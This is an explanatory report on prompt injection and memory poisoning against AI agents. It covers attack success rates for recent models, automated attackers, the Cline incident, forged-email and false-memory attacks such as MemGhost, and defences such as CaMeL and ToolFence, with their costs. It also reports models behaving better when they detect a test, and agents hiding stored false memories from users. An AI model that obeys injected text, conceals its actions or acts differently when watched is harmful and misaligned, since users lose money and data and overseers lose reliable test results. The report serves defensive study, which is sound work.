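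Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. Resending the same failed email achieves little, but an attacker who improves it after each failure may have a much better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. When different companies' assistants run on the same model, the attacker can also take wording that works against one and send it to the rest. An email that fails to get a payment today might still leave a false note for the assistant to read next month.

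The 63% figure for the office assistant is therefore a rough estimate, but the formula still shows that a persistent agent needs a far lower failure rate per item than an agent that reads ten web pages and stops.

### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a language model it trained to write successful attacks. In August, GPT-Red's injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In September, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. OpenAI then released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Their rates were 2.87% and 4.20%, calculated from figures in 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

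OpenAI and Anthropic also use attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, which test agents that write code, call tools or operate computers. The table includes figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Attacks | How success was counted | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Per attempt | 3.77 |
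| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red | Per attempt | 4.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red | Per attempt | 2.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Per attempt | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Over 129 scenarios | 0 |

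Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. In Gray Swan's 2025 test, Opus 4.5 already resisted attacks better than rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attacks succeeded as much as 92% of the time. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. In the table, the attack success rate for Opus 5 is about a quarter of the rate for GPT-6 Astra, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection.

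OpenAI's models improved much more against its own attacker, GPT-Red, than against Gray Swan's attacks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18, while Gray Swan's fell by a factor of about three. The two rates are counted differently, but that explains little of the gap. If we use the formula to convert Gray Swan's figures into rates per attempt, they fall from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5.

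A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red. Ye and colleagues found that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and Astra has had the most opportunity to learn GPT-Red's. The outside benchmark is probably a better guide to how Astra would do against a new attacker.

Users who pay for the largest model also seem to be better protected. GPT-6 Luna, which free users of ChatGPT received in October, obeyed GPT-Red's injections 20 times as often as Astra did. Its rate was higher than the 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI may have changed the attacks between the two tests. An office that switched its assistant to a cheaper model could lose most of the improvement in security.

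### How dots did

OpenAI tested dots separately because a dot reads far more new material than a chatbot. In the first test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails to a dot. GPT-Red had written 166 of them to try to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had details of the task, the available tools and the rules about when a dot must ask its user for permission. None of the 16,600 malicious emails sent over 100 runs succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests and notified or asked the user before doing anything risky.

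In a second, adaptive test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on what the dot had said and done in response to the previous version. Each version went to a new dot that had not seen the earlier ones. All 2,638 valid attempts failed.

These are very good results, but they don't show that the risk is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so any smaller p remains plausible. For 16,600 emails, 3/n is about 0.018%. At that rate, a dot that received 1,000 hostile emails would have about a 17% chance of obeying at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but this test is too small to establish that.

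The same calculation for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios gives an upper limit of 2.3%. The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic may have solved the problem therefore goes further than the data. Neither limit applies if attackers find a method unlike those in the tests.

Human testers found weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. OpenAI asked experienced testers to pose as colleagues, shopping websites and other automated services. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. But early tests revealed problems with how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

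Dots launched with some known vulnerabilities. OpenAI considered this acceptable because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either very broad permission from the user or advanced techniques spread over several services. The attacks were also often difficult to reproduce. The point about broad permission is weak, because marketing a product as able to handle everything encourages users to grant such permission.

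In another test, agents came across malicious posts on a message board while doing an unrelated browsing task. The posts urged them to disclose private information, promise favours or approve access they should have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions, and dots did not interact with the board at all.

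### Attackers who adapt

Developers of earlier defences also reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had done very well in their developers' own tests. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

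The defences were no weaker than before, but their designers had tested them mainly against existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence can look for whatever it misses. The models of autumn 2026 may not fail as often, because OpenAI and Anthropic now test with attackers that adapt. These results are still a good reason to give little weight to a low success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks.

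In the largest recent public contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

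The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the contest, much lower than the 4.7% in Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. Contest entries include clumsy first tries, most of which a benchmark of selected attacks leaves out. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a company deciding whether to connect an agent to its email, because a serious attacker will start with attacks that have worked before.

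Gray Swan ran the contest with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. This gave the contest unusual access and expertise, but some of the companies had a stake in the results. Human participants may also be weaker than the attackers that agents will face. OpenAI reported that, in an internal copy of the contest's environment, its model GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios.

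Automated attackers can find many more weaknesses than people do, although people found problems in dots that GPT-Red had missed. GPT-Red is not public, but Shilov and colleagues have also trained an automated attacker, so OpenAI is not the only organisation that can build one.

A smaller public challenge more closely resembled the office assistant's situation. Anyone could email an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Its instructions were that nothing in an email should lead it to disclose passwords, change its own files, run commands or send data to outsiders. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as further evidence that the laboratories' training is making injections much harder. He still wouldn't recommend using such an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

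### Attacks outside tests

These percentages measure how often attempted attacks succeed, not the chance that a company's agent will be hijacked this year. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which come from simulated environments. The real risk also depends on how many hostile items an agent reads, how good they are and what the agent has permission to do. An assistant that receives only spam aimed at human readers could have a high p and never be attacked.

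A few incidents show that attacks also happen outside demonstrations. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI system to sort bug reports, which anyone could post on the project's public page. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could hijack this system by putting an instruction in a report's title, and could eventually obtain the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. About a week later, somebody released an unauthorised version, apparently after using the same weakness. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated. Users downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it.

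One incident cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems read hostile text and ignored it. Counts of malicious instructions on web pages show that people are attempting attacks, but not whether any agent followed the instructions. Many of these counts also come from companies that sell protection against prompt injection and so have a reason to emphasise the danger.

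The number of reported thefts could easily be too low. After an attack like the poisoned invoice, a company may not discover the theft until much later, if at all, and may then blame a stolen password. For the same reason, it is only partly reassuring that EchoLeak is not known to have been used against customers.

### Jailbreaks

The leading models have also become harder to jailbreak, but progress has been less steady. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that could converse with it and change their approach based on its replies. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt, so the test gets harder with more attempts. Astra did better than earlier models.

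Astra also refused at high rates in a fixed test of requests about biological threats, violence and hacking. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have learned only to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product.

OpenAI found that its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from November, had lost some of this resistance to jailbreaks, and made them refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for reporting this plainly but notes that the added refusals only partly made up for the loss.

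Anthropic reported in September that testing of Claude Fable 5.1 had found no jailbreak of critical severity. The model may still be vulnerable to less severe ones, or to critical ones that the testers missed.

A user attempting a jailbreak sees the model's answer at once and can try again, while someone who sends an email containing a prompt injection may never learn what the assistant did with it. But a provider can watch for accounts that keep making suspicious requests and close them, and it has no such control over strangers who email its customers.

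Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz already considered highly aware of being tested. 鲍 reports a related problem with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which sometimes mistook obstacles in other safety tests for prompt injections. An agent that is suspicious because it expects a test could be less careful in ordinary use, when a malicious email looks like a routine invoice.

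## Which defences against prompt injection hold, and what do they cost?

A company can make its assistant less likely to obey a stranger's email, and it can limit the damage when the assistant does obey. If the assistant reads n hostile emails a year, obeys each with probability p and loses an average of D dollars each time, then

average yearly loss = n × p × D

If the company receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and each has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, it should expect about one successful attack a year. Training the model and filtering its email lower p, but nobody can say what p will be against next year's attacks. If the company's bank also refuses to pay more than $500 a month in total to new accounts, the company can lose at most $6,000 a year through such payments, even if the assistant obeys every attacker.

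Researchers usually compare defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. *PI-Hunter* (2026) lists the benchmark's four simulated settings as banking, the chat program Slack, an office workspace and travel booking. The agent gets one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and an attacker has planted text in something it will read. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, or both. Each defence therefore has two scores, the share of ordinary tasks completed and the attack success rate. The task score is needed because an agent could stop every attack by refusing all work.

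### Training the model to resist

SecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 that replied to so many emails without permission, learned to rank instructions by source from pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer, y₊, follows the user, and the other, y₋, follows an injected instruction. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22. Training lowers the probability of the bad answer but never to zero.

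*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested such training on AgentDojo with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. SecAlign lowered the attack success rate from 15.5% to 1.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 59.8% to 48.1%. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of longer tasks, of which SecAlign completed 55% and the original Llama only 10%. Attacks still succeeded 9.0% of the time, down from 11.9%. The two papers used different tasks and attacks, so it is unclear how this training affects performance on ordinary tasks.

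The training works only as well as its examples, so developers have automated the search for new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before finalizing an attack, the model can test and revise it several times in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on each draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives the model an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work and releases the new checkpoint.

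In one attack that the loop found, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the request. It sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply.

OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the retraining, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its later results with GPT-Red suggest that a loop like this protects best against the kinds of attack the loop's own attacker can find. The protection barely affects the user, since the agent runs no slower and needs no extra approvals.

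### Filters and guard models

A filter is usually a small model that reads each email before the assistant does and removes whatever looks like an injection. Suppose the office receives 200 emails a day, four of them hostile, and the filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On an average day it blocks 3.8 hostile emails and about 3.9 legitimate ones. Over 250 working days, it lets 50 hostile emails through.

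Those rates are also likely to get worse once attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise each injection over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. With the PIGuard filter protecting an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, but the revised ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. With another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On every model, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or a third filter, ProtectAI, because these filters removed text the agents needed.

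Filters do worst when an attacker lies instead of giving orders. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on 4,200 emails that falsely claimed permission to reply, and on a harmless version of each that differed in one clause. They measured how often a filter rated a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email. Two versions of Meta's filter Prompt Guard scored 43% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. No filter that reads only the email could reliably tell the two kinds apart, because it cannot check what the user has permitted.

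Other defences screen the agent's actions. *StepGuard* (2026) runs a guard model just before each tool call, so it can stop the assistant from sending contracts to a stranger even if the email looked innocent. When Li, Cao and Xiao had a model judge every tool call on the Agent Security Bench benchmark, attack success fell from 45.4% to 7.0%, but the agent took 3.6 times as long. In a survey of 41 defences, Wang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown of 3.1 times for a guard called Task Shield. A guard model may well miss an attack that changes only the account number on an expected payment.

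### Permissions and approval

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only answers questions about invoices doesn't need to open contracts or send email. A defence called Tool Filter automates this by having a model pick the tools for each task at the start and withholding the rest. It doesn't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as one that sends a payment to the wrong account. To prevent that, the company also has to restrict the tool's inputs, for example by allowing payments only to suppliers on a list.

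Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harm that involves no theft, such as deleting a file.

The office assistant has all three properties, so the company would have to remove one. It could let the assistant read email only from known clients, but an attacker who had taken over a client's account would still get through. It could withhold the client files, but then the assistant could not write invoices. The most practical choice is probably to let the assistant read and draft freely, but have the bookkeeper check any email to an unapproved address before it is sent. Meta accepts that an injection could still put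 false information in the agent's answers.

Checking drafts takes attention. An assistant that sends 40 emails a day to addresses outside the approved list would ask for approval 10,000 times a year, and perhaps one request would be an attacker's. Li, Cao and Xiao warn of approval fatigue and cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Since nearly all the requests are legitimate, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test would mix in harmful requests and count how many of them users catch. Li, Cao and Xiao did not run such a test.

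Asking users for approval less often should help. OpenAI has its browser agent ask before consequential actions such as purchases and emails, and recommends that users keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't need a login. The office could require approval only for new recipients and for files that have never left the company. But somebody has to write those rules, and 10 of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey depend on users to write rules or grant permissions. It is still unclear how well ordinary users would do this.

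### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents the text an agent reads from determining its actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent into a model that plans and a model that reads, and adds a record of where every piece of data came from (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant, "Send Hartley its March invoice, at the address in its latest email." An attacker has forged that email. It contains a false address and an order to attach the company's latest contracts.

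1. The planning model receives the bookkeeper's request and a description of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program:

```
mail = latest_email(sender="Hartley")
address = ask_reader("Where should invoices go?", mail, EmailAddress)
invoice = read_file("Hartley-March.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the forged email and stores it under the name "mail". The planning model never sees it.
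3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and has to return an email address. The order to attach contracts has no effect, because the reading model cannot call a tool or send instructions to the planner. But the model can return the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the address carries the label of the email it came from. The invoice's label allows only the company and Hartley to read it.
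5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The company's policy looks up the address in its client records. The attacker's address isn't there, so the policy denies the call.

If Hartley really had moved to a new address, the same policy would have blocked a genuine invoice, and the bookkeeper would have had to confirm the change, preferably by phone.

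### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee covers which tools run and in what order. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The agent can follow only the paths in a plan written from the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, an email can affect which one runs, but it cannot add a fifth line to the program above, however persuasive it is.

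CaMeL's plan does not protect the values that pass through it. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of an email, the attacker can still make the summary false. Only the policies can stop a bad value from reaching a tool. The planning model also reads tool descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so someone who can edit them can influence the plan.

Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL and several other defences with the model Qwen3-max. They used AgentDojo and AgentLAB. In AgentLAB, an attack is spread over several records that the agent reads during a long task.

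| Defence | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | Attack success, AgentDojo (%) | Attack success, AgentLAB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 21.2 | 76.3 |
| PromptArmor, a filter | 63.2 | 0.8 | 60.3 |
| Tool Filter | 48.3 | 1.5 | 40.4 |
| CaMeL | 43.1 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| ToolFence | 64.3 | 0.0 | 29.4 |

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four models tested. But with Qwen3-max, the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than an unprotected agent, and in a timed subset it took almost 13 times as long. On AgentLAB, CaMeL halved the attack success rate to 35.2%. Attacks probably still succeeded because many of them supply false data for steps the plan already contains. In another benchmark, where attackers poisoned the tool descriptions, CaMeL reduced their success rate from 38.1% to 12.3%.

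These measurements come from a team with a competing system, so they may not show CaMeL at its best. Ma and colleagues, who also have a competing defence, reached a similar conclusion with five other models. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most. The loss may be smaller with the best models of late 2026, since CaMeL depends on a model's ability to write a complete plan in code.

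### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can run for an hour and then fail at the last line. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. It turns the program into a map of every state the program could reach, then uses a standard verification tool to test rules such as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. Other rules can cover the order of steps, such as requiring approval before payment. If a plan breaks a rule, the tool returns an example path that breaks it, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues treat every loop as able to stop after any number of rounds, so the check may reject some safe plans.

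Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. They built a system of three CaMeL-protected agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to an outside address.

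Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Giving each agent its own CaMeL therefore left only a small weakness against those attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL made agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

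Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because a planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote checks such as "is a cookie banner visible?" and a separate branch for each answer. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could still choose which branch the agent followed. In one attack, the agent clicked an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner and landed on the attacker's site.

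The policies are a weakness in all these designs. Ma and colleagues note that systems which track the origin of data withstand reworded attacks only if their policies are correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments because any selection would have been arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues also left them out, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Both sets of results therefore show how well a fixed plan works without policies, which a company would still have to write.

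Writing these rules means deciding which work to make harder. Under the rule above about sending money, the assistant could never pay an invoice using the account number printed on it. A looser rule could allow the payment if the number matches the supplier's record. This would stop a forger who changes the number, provided the record is right and the assistant cannot edit it after reading an email. A person would still have to handle the first payment to a new supplier.

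### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works when the request determines the steps. It fails if the bookkeeper says, "Do whatever the courier's email asks so that they can collect the parcel," because the planning model cannot determine whether the email asks for a form, a phone number or a customs code. Fides, a design related to CaMeL, plans one step at a time but also hides the tool results from its planner. Foerster and colleagues point out that neither design can handle tasks whose steps come from untrusted text.

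Most of the defences in Wang and colleagues' survey cannot support such tasks either. All five benchmarks in the survey left these tasks out, so a defence could reject every instruction in a document without losing points. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks they wrote for AgentDyn require this, and they cover shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from someone other than the user, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first.

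With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.33 | 37.80 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.00 | 27.61 |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.00 | 27.15 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.00 | 1.67 |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Tool Filter | Picks the tools at the start | 8.33 | 4.22 |
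| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.67 | 1.69 |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, and a model reviews departures from it | 30.00 | 0.83 |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan at the start | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little here because an agent that cannot do the work gives an attacker little to hijack. Every defence that kept attack success below 5% also lost at least 40% of the ordinary work.

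AgentDyn is a deliberately hard test. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, although asking is the obvious way for a cautious agent to proceed. Most office work is probably more predictable than AgentDyn's tasks and less predictable than AgentDojo's. The attacks also followed a fixed template, so the low attack rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

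Open-ended requests are also more dangerous. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. The difference remained with PIGuard, where revised attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on the most open requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones. If a user asks the agent to follow a list, the attacker only has to write something that looks like another item on it. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

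Wang and colleagues built a small benchmark, AgentPI, for tasks of this kind. Two of the stronger defences, Progent and MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool. But they brought no significant improvement when the attacker changed a value, invented a fact that decided between two actions, or distorted a calculation. For example, if the assistant is meant to book a courier once the goods are ready, an attacker can falsely write that they are ready. These tests used only GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might notice more of the lies. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces another benchmark, AgentLure, which combines the same kind of task with attacks written to fit it.

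Li, Cao and Xiao's own defence, ToolFence, allows the plan to grow. At the start, a model that has seen only the user's request lists the permissions the task needs. If the agent later proposes something outside that list, a separate model reviews the proposal and can grant a narrow permission, which ordinary software then enforces. In a test on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with these extra permissions and 35.8% without them.

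The protection depends heavily on how narrow the grants are. On a set of proposed banking actions, granting the use of a tool without further conditions let through 89.29% of the unauthorised ones. Requiring the right source for each value, the right stage of the task and a limited number of uses reduced this to 5.95%, while still allowing every legitimate proposal. ToolFence gains this flexibility by letting a model decide what to add, so it cannot guarantee, as CaMeL does, that the agent will keep to a plan made before it read anything. An agent using ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected one, and attacks still succeeded in 29.4% of AgentLAB cases with Qwen3-max.

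### Defences over a year of use

A defence that only lowers p protects a persistent agent less and less as hostile emails accumulate. The company can offset this by installing new checkpoints and filters as developers find new attacks. But if it also retrains the assistant every night on its own logs, each update could weaken the resistance that the developer trained into the model.

A fixed plan protects the assistant however many emails it reads, but only while the system tracks where its data came from. Meta's rule applies to one session and treats a fresh context window as a new start. A persistent agent can carry an attacker's sentence into the next session in its notes, so it may process untrusted input even in a session where it opens no email. The failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents could then occur between sessions, with a note in place of the pasted summary.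 To prevent this, the scaffold would have to store the origin labels with the notes. ToolFence treats anything in memory as data, so a stored record that the bookkeeper once approved a payment cannot authorise another one.

Human approval probably gets less reliable over time. A bookkeeper who has seen eight months of harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people grant them when a task needs them and seldom remove them.

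But a long history can reduce the number of approvals that strict rules require. By December the company has a list of often-used client addresses and supplier accounts, so the assistant needs approval only for any others. ToolFence uses past decisions in a similar way. For example, it records that it allowed a payment whose amount and recipient both came from the user, but it doesn't store the amount or the recipient. This halved the number of times a model had to review an action without changing the attack success rate.

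## What happens when an attack reaches an agent's memory or weights?

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in an agent's memory store so that they affect later sessions. An attacker who gets one false sentence into the office assistant's notes may never have to send another email. If the company also trains the assistant on its own logs, the sentence can change the model's weights too. This is data poisoning, the planting of examples in training data.

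Suppose that in early March the assistant receives an email that appears to come from Marlow, a printing firm the company uses. The sender writes that Marlow has changed banks, gives a new account number, and adds that the bookkeeper has already confirmed the change by phone. None of this is true. The email contains no command, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would probably let it through.

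On the day the email arrives, there is a copy in the mailbox, another in the assistant's context and an entry in the scaffold's log. The bookkeeper could notice the email if she reads the mailbox herself, or if the assistant mentions the new account in its morning report. The attack is still easy to remove, because someone can delete the email and the copy in the context disappears when the session ends.

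### From email to note

Before the session ends, the assistant writes a note: "Marlow has a new bank account. Bookkeeper confirmed." It leaves out that both statements came from an outside email. Anyone who opens the notes can read the line, but only someone who knows that the phone call never happened would find it odd. If the assistant has not used the note yet, deleting the note and the email still undoes the attack.

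Early research on such attacks usually assumed that the attacker could write to the memory store directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to produce and store misleading records, such as ones linking one patient's number to another patient's data. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up the second patient instead.

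The team tested agents that queried hospital records, shopped online and answered exam questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attempts put a misleading record into memory, and the agent then followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the target. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for one of the shopping agents. In one test with patient numbers, it fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries from other users rose from 25 to 100, but it hardly changed in the online shop.

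A stranger couldn't use MINJA on the office assistant, because only employees can give it requests. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a route that is open to strangers. The attacker puts text in a document, web page or email that the assistant will read, hoping that it will store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attack therefore has to succeed three times:

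P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The study tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories meant to change what an agent does, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. In later sessions, a separate memory manager retrieved at least 90% of the poisoned memories when the user's request was on a related topic, and at most 18% when it was not. Agents that retrieved a poisoned memory for a related task acted on it 60 to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

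That last range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating such a figure as an overall success rate. For Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the three rates for agent actions gives an overall success rate of about 4% (6.5% × 94% × 60%). Across the models, the full attack succeeded in 3.0 to 66.0% of related tasks when it targeted an agent's actions, and in 41.0 to 73.9% when it targeted what the assistant said in conversation.

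The highest success rates against email agents come from MemGhost, an attack published in July 2026. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the attack as a single email, which the attacker sends without seeing how the agent responds. They delivered the email through a real mail server to an inbox that also held harmless messages. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a new session.

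On 56 test cases in which agents checked email in the background, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software running Sonnet 4.6. When a user had just asked the agents to check email, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five kinds of simple, hand-written attack never succeeded against either agent, so a test with only these attacks would have made both agents look safe.

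These models are older than those of autumn 2026, which resist ordinary injections much better. But GPT-Red's failed emails to OpenAI's dots were not meant to plant false memories, so they are weak evidence about that kind of attack.

Users have the best chance of noticing an attack while the agent is writing the false memory. When users in a further test asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, MemGhost's success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still stored the false memory 67.9% of the time, but its reply usually revealed the attack. This defence depends on somebody reading the reply and deleting the false memory. Zhang and colleagues expect users to look at memory files rarely, and less often as the files grow.

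### From note to the agent's own knowledge

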